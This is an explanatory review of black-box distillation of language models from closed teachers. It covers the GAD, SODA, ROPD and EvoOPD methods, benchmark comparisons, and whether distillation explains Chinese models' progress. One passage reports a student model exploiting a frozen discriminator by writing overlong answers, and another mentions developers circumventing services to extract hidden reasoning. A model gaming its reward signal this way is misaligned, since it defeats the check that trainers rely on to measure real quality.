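|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's probabilities | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| The sample "large" (60% of the time) | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The sample "big" (30%) | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Another sample (10%) | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Over many samples, the last three rows average out to the first. But the most likely single sample raises the student's probability of "large", which is already too high. A group could request the same word 100 times and estimate the probability of "big" with a typical error of about five percentage points, but that would cover only one position in one answer.

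Any student can train on a teacher's text, but matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities and a shared tokenizer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest closed models usually offer neither.

### Sequence-level distillation

Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation in 2016. It treats the whole answer as the target. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability q(u) for every possible answer u to a prompt:

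loss = −Σ q(u) × ln p(u)

Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different answers of just ten tokens. The method replaces the sum with one answer, û, that the teacher actually wrote:

loss ≈ −ln p(û) = −Σ ln p(û_j | the prompt and all earlier tokens of û)

If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. Lambert shows that training with this loss is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and that it minimises forward KL.

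In practice, a group goes through four steps:

1. It chooses prompts, such as difficult problems on the subject it wants the student to learn.
2. It samples one or more answers to each from the teacher, usually at a temperature above zero so that they differ.
3. It filters the answers. According to *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), common criteria are length, correctness and how well an answer suits the particular student.
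4. It fine-tunes the student on what remains.

A developer can train a small student model on text written by a large teacher model, which is roughly how Stanford made Alpaca. The method is cheap and stable, but the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its style. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, the decisions are which button to click on a web page or what to answer, and the student has to learn the teacher's unfamiliar phrasing as well.

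### Mistakes that the teacher did not make

Suppose the teacher works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adding them to get 408. A student trains on thousands of solutions like this. In a test, it writes 17 × 20 = 360. None of its training examples continued from a wrong product, so it has had no practice noticing and correcting such an error. It will probably follow the usual pattern, add 68 and answer 428.

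This weakness is called exposure bias, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the reference text that a model continues during training and the model's own text, which it continues in use. After one mistake, the student has to continue text that its training data did not cover, so another mistake is more likely.

Lambert borrows a result from imitation learning, the study of how to train machines by demonstration. If a student has a fixed chance of error at each step and, in the worst case, gets every step after an error wrong too, the expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the answer's length. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of error per token, a 100-token answer would have about five wrong tokens on average, and a 200-token answer about 19. If the student recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Lambert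 calls this more of an analogy for language models, since a token that differs from the teacher's choice is often harmless. The result still suggests why the problem should be worse for long reasoning traces than for Alpaca's short answers.

On-policy training addresses exposure bias by having the student write the text and the teacher respond to it. With a white-box teacher, the training program simply calculates ln q − ln p for each token the student wrote. In the earlier example, this is ln 0.6 − ln 0.8 = −0.29 for "large" and ln 0.3 − ln 0.1 = +1.10 for "big", so training makes "large" less likely and "big" more likely. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes versions that use the whole vocabulary, the student's few most likely tokens, or only the token it picked. Even the last version needs the teacher's probability for a token the teacher did not choose, and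 closed services no longer provide this.

### Getting more from the teacher's text

Reasoning traces are the most obvious addition. They show the intermediate steps, and if they include the teacher's false starts and corrections, they also give the student some practice in recovering from errors. Because closed services now hide these traces, researchers have looked for substitutes. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) asks the teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it, using only text that the service returns openly. It tests this method on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, treating both as closed, and records the version and date of its requests. An expanded solution can explain an answer well without being the reasoning that led to it.

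Rejection sampling keeps only the answers that pass a check, such as a comparison with a known result or a set of software tests. It also removes many of the hardest problems from the student's training data. If the teacher gives four answers to each problem, a problem it solves half the time has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer, but a problem it solves 5% of the time has only a 19% chance. The filter can also keep a solution that reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

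Preference pairs give the student examples of what to avoid. The teacher picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the student more likely to produce that answer and less likely to produce the other. If the student wrote the answers, the pairs reflect its own mistakes. But the pairs are fixed once the teacher has ranked them, so they become less relevant as the student improves.

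### Teacher scores on the student's own attempts

A closed teacher can grade the student's text, even though it can't supply probabilities for it. The grades can then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The student makes several attempts at one prompt, and training makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

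A single grade gives the student little information about what was wrong with its answer. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROPD, a method in which the teacher writes a marking scheme for every prompt. The teacher first writes four answers and the student makes eight attempts. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes four to twelve yes-or-no criteria that its own answers tend to meet and the student's do not, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It checks every attempt against these criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the attempt meets.

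In one example, the student had to find a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2,024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd. One attempt had mostly sound reasoning but missed the general proof, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Under the marking scheme, they scored 17 and 5 points out of 22, or 0.77 and 0.23. Under a single overall grade, they scored 0.70 and 0.55, so the invented derivation was penalized much less.

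Hong and colleagues also tested ROPD against white-box methods, with the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B as teacher and Qwen3-4B as student. These are average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Method | What it uses from the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text | 17.3% |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities | 32.8% |
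| On-policy distillation, stronger version | Probabilities | 35.3% |
| ROPD | Text | 45.9% |
| None (teacher itself) | Nothing | 56.5% |

Surprisingly, text did better than probabilities. Hong and colleagues attribute this to how well each signal tracks correctness. When one correct and one incorrect attempt were picked at random, the marking scheme scored the correct one higher 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, worse than guessing, apparently because they favoured fluent text over correct solutions in an unfamiliar style.

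But ROPD's marking schemes always give heavy weight to the final answer, so part of the benefit could come from ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, included that comparison, with Google's closed Gemini-3.6-Flash as the teacher. Their averages cover six sets of competition problems:

| Method | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
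|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 7.8% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 8.0% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no teacher | 15.8% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| ROPD | 22.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| EvoOPD | 25.0% | 40.4% | 46.9% |

Reinforcement learning without a teacher produced 80% of EvoOPD's total gain for the 4B student and about half for the other two. On programming problems, GRPO without a teacher beat ROPD at every size, and EvoOPD beat GRPO by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Groups that can check answers automatically therefore have reason to try reinforcement learning without a teacher before paying for a closed judge.

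The gains may also partly restore abilities that the student already had. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out a long reasoning trace before answering, and the results above all come from tests with it off. Hong and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 as teacher include both modes. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ROPD raised the student's score from 24% to 65% without thinking mode, but the untrained student scored 70% with thinking mode on. With thinking mode on, ROPD added about six points on average over the four sets of problems.

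### Written feedback

Zhu and colleagues' own method uses the teacher's comments but not its grades. Suppose the student makes eight attempts at a problem and an automatic check finds two of them correct. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so every token of a wrong attempt gets a penalty of 0.25. In the attempt that answered 428, even the tokens of "17 × 4 = 68" get this penalty, although that step is correct.

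In EvoOPD, the closed teacher reads the student's wrong attempt, marks the error and writes a hint that does not give away the answer. The training program then recomputes the student's probabilities for the same tokens with the hint in the prompt. If the probability of "360" falls from 50% to 5% with the hint, its log-probability changes by ln 0.05 − ln 0.5 = −2.30, and training penalises that token more heavily. A bad hint does limited harm because the teacher's comment can increase a penalty but can't turn a wrong attempt into a good example.

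The results depended heavily on what the researchers requested from the teacher. The 1.7B student averaged 16.5% on mathematics with no hints, 18.0% with free-form hints, and 20.9% when the requests followed fixed rules about what to look for and how much detail to give. It reached 25.0% when the system also revised those rules as the student improved. This took about 187 million teacher tokens, roughly half of them input. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, they would cost about $1,100 if the service bills the teacher's reasoning as output.

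*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long tasks. The student can consult a stronger closed model while it works, and the system saves the successful attempts. When the student later tries such a task alone, the training program computes the student's probabilities with and without a saved attempt in the prompt, and uses the difference as feedback. The student gradually learns to work without the closed model.

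Methods that collect grades or comments during training have to keep calling the teacher throughout. ROPD calls it about 13 times per prompt, or roughly 220,000 times over Hong and colleagues' main mathematics run, and they put the cost of a full run at about $1,500. They also used a model name ending in "latest", so the model behind that name could change even before OpenAI retires it.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

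*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2025) introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method that scores the student's attempts without calling the teacher again. GAD trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator's score is the student's reward, so the student gets a higher reward when its answers are harder to distinguish from the teacher's.

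For a prompt x, let y_t be the teacher's saved answer and G(x) the student's attempt. The discriminator D gives each a score. Training pursues opposite goals for the two models:

max over G, min over D: average of −ln σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the discriminator's loss is −ln σ(2) ≈ 0.13. Training the discriminator lowers this loss by widening the gap between the scores. If the student improves and scores 1.5, the loss rises to −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the discriminator could not tell the two answers apart, the loss would be −ln σ(0) ≈ 0.69.

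*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal discriminator would score an answer y as ln[q(y)/p(y)], plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log ratio that a white-box teacher supplies for each token, here applied to the whole answer. In principle, then, GAD uses samples of text to estimate a ratio that the closed service withholds. A real discriminator has only one teacher answer per prompt and can be quite far from the ideal.

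Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 real user requests. They made the discriminator from a copy of the student, with an added component that outputs a score, and trained in two stages:

1. In the warm-up, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to prefer those answers to the student's.
2. In two further passes, the student makes eight attempts at each prompt. The discriminator scores them, GRPO updates the student, and the discriminator trains on the new attempts.

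Warming up both the student and the discriminator improves the result. With the 7B student, the full method scored 50.8 on the main test. Without the student's warm-up, the score fell to 49.7 because the discriminator could tell the models apart too easily at first. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 of plain fine-tuning. The discriminator also has to keep learning. With a frozen discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

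For the main results, another closed model, GPT-4o, wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and then graded both that and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The final score is the student's share of the combined grade, so 50 means that the two were equally good. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the main test of user requests and on three other sets of instructions:

| Model | User requests | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
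|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, the teacher | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Original student | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |

GAD improved the student more than fine-tuning did, but the test can hardly support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The original student was only 1.7 points behind the teacher on user requests and slightly ahead on Vicuna, so the scale barely separates the two models. GAD also lengthened the student's answers on the main test from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. GPT-4o was instructed to grade "level of detail" among other qualities, which may have favored the longer answers. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as the teacher, which creates a risk of preference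 leakage.

Human judgments are better evidence for the smaller claim. Judges compared answers from the GAD students with answers from the original and fine-tuned models. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the GAD student's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time. They did not compare the students with GPT-5-Chat.

GAD seems to work much better for conversation than for mathematics. In Hong and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.2 as teacher, it raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME only from 24% to 28%, while methods in which the teacher graded the student's attempts reached 62% to 65%. They suspect that the discriminator could tell teacher from student so easily that its scores no longer distinguished one attempt from another. The discriminator also learns to recognise answers that resemble the teacher's, and a wrong solution can look much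 like a right one.

### SODA and two refinements

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, dispense with the discriminator. Before training, the original student answers every prompt once. Each answer forms a preference pair with the teacher's, on the assumption that a small model's answer is nearly always worse. After a warm-up on the teacher's text, the student trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO):

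loss = −ln σ(β × [change in ln p(teacher's answer) − change in ln p(student's old answer)])

Here, p is the probability the student gives an answer, and changes are measured from the end of its warm-up. With β = 0.1, suppose ln p has risen by 5 for the teacher's answer and fallen by 15 for the student's old one. The loss is then −ln σ(2) ≈ 0.13, down from 0.69 at the start. The formula closely resembles GAD's, but uses the student's own probabilities instead of the discriminator's scores.

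SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons across four students, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours on eight H100 processors instead of about 40, with 27% less memory. The saving is large enough to be convincing, but the difference in quality is less certain because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the earlier paper and graded their own students slightly differently, for example by showing GPT-4o each pair of answers in both orders.

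The negative examples have to come from the student. Answers from another company's small model lowered the two test students' scores by about a point, and deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 1.5 to 2.2. Replacing the student's original answers with new ones partway through training also made the results worse. Chen and colleagues think this is because the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. For the same reason, they do not recommend SODA for students of around 72 billion parameters or more.

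Two groups kept GAD's discriminator and changed how it works. Ma and colleagues at Meta noticed that it trains only on the student's latest attempts and can lose the ability to recognise older mistakes. They keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each training batch from it. If the teacher gives good answers 80% of the time and the current student 20%, an ideal discriminator trained only on current attempts would score good answers 2.77 higher than bad ones. If earlier versions of the student gave good answers half the time, the mixed batch reduces that gap to 2.01, so one unusual batch of attempts has less effect on the reward.

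Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a different fault. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher from the student, but GRPO relies on differences among the student's eight attempts. In about 8.5% of groups, the eight scores were nearly the same, and because GRPO divides by their spread, it magnified tiny and largely accidental differences. Their method, GRGC, trains the discriminator to produce scores that roughly follow a bell curve, then raises each standardised score to the power of 1.5 to exaggerate the larger differences. Scores of 2 and 0.5 become 2.83 and 0.35, so the first is eight times the second instead of four.

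| Method | What it changes in GAD | Reported gain over GAD | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Replaces the discriminator with one fixed set of the student's answers | 0.9 points on average | About a tenth of the training time |
| Persistent negatives (Ma and colleagues) | Trains the discriminator on old attempts as well as new ones | 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the judge and student | Same amount of discriminator training |
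| GRGC (Cui and colleagues) | Spreads out the scores within each group | 0.5 to 2.6 points per test, with GPT-5-Chat as teacher | About 0.1% more time per step |

The gains come from different students and judges, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. Neither Ma's group nor Cui's included SODA in its main comparisons, though a small research group would most want a comparison with SODA because it takes so little time.

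Both groups also reran GAD. Ye and colleagues had originally reported that GAD beat fine-tuning by 1.6 points on user requests with Qwen2.5-7B. Ma and colleagues measured differences of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.8 points with three open-weight judges. Cui and colleagues found that GAD did slightly worse than fine-tuning on two of the four tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student. GAD usually helps, but the benefit can be small and depends heavily on the judge.

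### Which runs can outlast the teacher

Methods that use only saved answers can be run without calling the teacher again, an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure. Chen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both trained this way on the roughly 192,000 GPT-5-Chat answers that Microsoft had released with GAD. The table assumes that the makers saved everything the teacher returned.

| Method | Access needed | Calls to the teacher | Can others repeat the training after the teacher's retirement? |
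|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, on fixed text | Token probabilities | One pass over each text, before or during training | Yes, with the weights or saved probabilities |
| White-box, on-policy | Probabilities for the student's tokens | Throughout training | Only with the weights |
| Sequence-level distillation | Text | One per prompt, before training | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | Text, and a way to check it | Several per prompt, before training | Yes |
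| Teacher-ranked pairs | Text | One or more per pair, before training | Yes |
| Teacher as judge | Text | At least one per attempt, throughout training | No |
| ROPD | Text | About 13 per prompt, throughout training | No |
| EvoOPD | Text | About one per wrong attempt, throughout training | No |
| GAD, with or without the refinements | Text | One per prompt, before training | Yes |
| SODA | Text | One per prompt, before training | Yes |

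Checking a published result can require repeating the grading as well as the training. GPT-4o graded the students in the GAD and SODA papers, so once OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, nobody will be able to score retrained students with the same grader. Ma et al. and Cui et al. relied mainly on open-weight judges, so others can repeat their grading.

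## How much of the teacher's capability does the student gain?

The first distilled chat models looked nearly as good as their teachers. Alpaca won about half of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, and Vicuna's developers estimated that their 2023 model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models had gained ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

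### The 2023 imitation study

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's output. They built a broad dataset from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. For a narrow one, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts in Wikipedia.

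About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the broad students with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends. Accuracy on Natural Questions told a different story:

| Student | No ChatGPT data | Broad data | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
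| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, which scored 31, while training on the broad data lowered both students' scores. Adding more broad data also did not improve general knowledge or programming, but using a larger base model did.

The students' ratings did not match their accuracy because they had learned the features of ChatGPT's answers that raters could easily see. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time and the best-trained student 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example about machine learning algorithms, the student copied ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary, but its explanation was entirely wrong. A crowd worker would need to know the subject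 or spend time checking to notice the error. The human test also excluded programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the ratings did not reflect errors in code.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data amounted to roughly a thousandth of a pretraining set. If ChatGPT's answer includes a fact that LLaMA never learned, training on that answer rewards LLaMA for confidently stating something specific without the knowledge to support it, which teaches it to guess.

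Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring. Natural Questions requires an exact match, which favours a student trained on short answers over one trained to chat. The study also covered only simple fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported much larger gains on tests with answers that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. These are the scores for the Qwen students on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

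| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

A likely reason for the improvement is that a trace breaks a problem into steps the student can already perform. Most base models have learned the rules of algebra, and R1's traces show when to apply them, how to check a result and when to abandon an approach. This explanation is consistent with the 2023 view of fine-tuning, since the traces help the student use what it has already learned.

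DeepSeek also tested whether the student needed a teacher at all. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model makes it possible to estimate how much R1's text added:

share of the gap closed = (distilled student − student without a teacher) / (teacher − student without a teacher)

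| Test | Without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled score as a share of R1's | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 91% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 87% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 87% | 66% |

Distillation closed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap to R1, which is a lot for fine-tuning on text. Dividing the student's score by R1's suggests that nearly everything transferred, but that ratio overstates the teacher's contribution because it includes abilities the base model could have developed alone.

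DeepSeek owned R1, an open-weight model, so it had every trace in full. It trained the students on R1's text without using token probabilities, so a closed service that returned complete traces could have supplied equally good data. The experiment does not show what a student would gain from the final answers and summaries that closed services now return. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and that developers who distil closed models get the reasoning by circumventing the service's intended behaviour.

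### Where transfer runs out

Smaller students gain less of the teacher's capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this point with the R1 students and says it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The size gap can differ between storage and computation, though. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32B student is about a twentieth of R1's size in storage but does nearly as much computation per token.

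*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning, or from a mixture of simple and complex examples. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests this is because developers train reasoning models to solve problems and don't reward them for writing solutions that a small model can follow.

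Those comparisons included only distilled students. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) added each student's score before distillation. It used six Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. In most configurations, training on the teacher's reasoning made the student worse. A developer who only compared teachers would often have been choosing between two distilled models that were both worse than the original student.

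This conflicts with DeepSeek's results less than it seems to. The students in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* were instruction-tuned models that could already reason fairly well. The long traces they trained on came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests, far below R1. A student that already reasons well may gain little from a mediocre teacher, and can lose reasoning patterns that worked.

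Distillation supplies a method of reasoning more easily than it supplies knowledge the base model lacks. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 83.9% on MATH-500 but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The 70B Llama student scored slightly lower than the 32B Qwen student on AIME (70.0% against 72.6%) but higher on GPQA (65.2% against 62.1%). The larger model may have known more science, although the two come from different families and the difference is small. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that require recalling facts. But human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, a result similar to the crowd workers' judgments in 2023.

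Gains in one subject are a poor guide to gains in another. Epoch AI estimated that distillation had cut the pretraining compute needed for the R1 students by several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It regards the difference as suspicious because developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks. The 2023 study found the same unevenness on a smaller scale, with its narrow data improving factual answers while its broad data did not.

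There is less evidence about long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions and sees the result of each. DeepSeek's tables for its students include no such tasks. In principle, they should be harder to distil than mathematics. If a student edits the wrong file early on, all the later results it sees differ from those in the teacher's records, a severe form of exposure bias. Lambert argued in February 2026 that Claude had become more valuable as a teacher of this kind of work than it had been for earlier skills. But he and Epoch AI expect developers to need large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

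### Sounding like the teacher and solving what it solves

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, provides a formal way to measure resemblance. A judge sees answers from either the teacher or the student and guesses which model wrote them. The judge's advantage is:

advantage = |probability of a correct guess − ½|

A judge with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 0.5 is always right. A student is behaviourally indistinguishable from its teacher, within a limit ε, if no judge in a stated class has an advantage above ε. The definition also specifies the kinds of prompt, the number of questions and how much computation the judge may use, because a stronger judge or different prompts could change the result.

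Hasan fine-tuned a 0.5B Qwen and a 1B Llama on 4,000 answers from a 3B teacher in the same family, and tested them on 1,000 new prompts.

| Student | Measure | Before distillation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Similarity in meaning to the teacher's answers | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Qwen | Advantage of a DistilBERT classifier | 0.278 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | Advantage of a Llama judge comparing pairs | 0.158 | 0.081 |
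| Llama | Similarity in meaning to the teacher's answers | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Llama | Advantage of a DistilBERT classifier | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Llama | Advantage of a RoBERTa classifier | 0.157 | 0.001 |

One classifier could not tell the Llama student from its teacher at all, but the other could, so how much a low advantage shows depends on the judge. For Qwen, the differences the pairwise judge still detected were mainly in formatting, in technical subjects and in replies to prompts with typos or unusual wording.

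None of these measures checks whether an answer is correct. In the earlier multiplication example, the student followed the teacher's layout for 17 × 24 but reached 428 instead of 408. The two answers have almost the same wording, so a judge that does not do the multiplication cannot tell them apart. A student that replied only "408" would be easy to distinguish from the teacher, even though its answer is correct. This may partly explain GAD's weak results in mathematics.

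### How much distillation explains Chinese models

The gains are hard to measure even in a controlled experiment, and much harder when the developer does not disclose what it did. In November 2026, a US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two other people called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, so nobody else can check what they know.

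Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Documents like these are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but they do not show how much worse the leading Chinese models would be without it.

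*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American policy organisation SCSP, measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but had grown to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation, but it accepts that such scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from progress made in China.

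Timing is only weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to the catch-up. Anthropic's largest count is more than 28.8 million exchanges, which it attributes to Alibaba-affiliated operators. These took place from April to June 2026, long after the steepest part of the catch-up, so they cannot have caused it, although earlier, uncounted distillation might have contributed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call distillation's influence "plausibly significant", but they also list several other ways in which Chinese developers may benefit from the United States, including smuggled processors, purchased training environments and returning researchers. Even a reliable estimate of everything China gained from American AI would therefore not show how much came from distillation.

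Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that distillation was probably not a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. He expected large benefits where a developer had no established training process for a skill, but recalled many cases in which a teacher's output unexpectedly made the student worse. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important. He argued that it is most useful for getting started in a new subject, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead, and that a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows. He also pointed out that Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

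Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra went further in a June 2026 essay, arguing that distilled data mostly provide a "cold start", enough initial ability for reinforcement learning to improve on, and that the large gains come later from the model's own attempts. Chinese developers who lost access to American models could make their own starting examples by rejection sampling, or pay experts to write them. Zyphra also trains on other models' output, so Millidge has direct knowledge of the practice but also some interest in defending it.

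DeepSeek's published results support part of this argument. Reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on examples first, raised the AIME score of its largest base model from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which also went through fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning, reached 79.8%. The extra stages helped much more on other tests, raising the score on LiveCodeBench from 50.0% to 65.9% and on a test of following instructions from 46.6% to 83.3%.

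The argument is weaker for small models. The 32B model trained without a teacher performed far worse than the distilled one, and DeepSeek's early attempts to train 7B and 16B models with reinforcement learning alone did not meaningfully improve their AIME results. Losing access to good teachers would therefore probably hurt the developer of a small model more than a company that can run reinforcement learning on a very large one.

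Epoch AI takes a position between the American official's and Millidge's. It tentatively estimates that distillation can let a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power without removing it. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of that project, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

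| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed | An unnamed US official | Private assessment |
| It is one factor among several | Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers | Private knowledge |
| Four Chinese companies had over 44.8 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | The provider's own records, which outsiders cannot check |
| Chinese developers widely train on American models' output | Reuters | Public and corporate documents |
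| The gap shrank sharply, then widened somewhat | SCSP, from Epoch AI's index | Public benchmarks, which do not identify a cause |
| Distillation can save several-fold in computing | Epoch AI | Public benchmarks and rough inference |
| Reinforcement learning now matters more | Lambert and Millidge | Professional judgement, partly supported by DeepSeek's published tests |

The public evidence best fits Epoch AI's estimate. Distillation can produce large gains, particularly in small models, but no published evidence supports calling it the main cause of China's progress.

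### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start with two copies of the same base model and train only one of them on the teacher's text. The other should be trained on the same prompts, but without the teacher's answers. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset, so if only one copy got them, researchers would credit the teacher with the work of the people who found them. Researchers should also report the base model's score before training, to show whether either kind of training made the model worse, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* found can happen.

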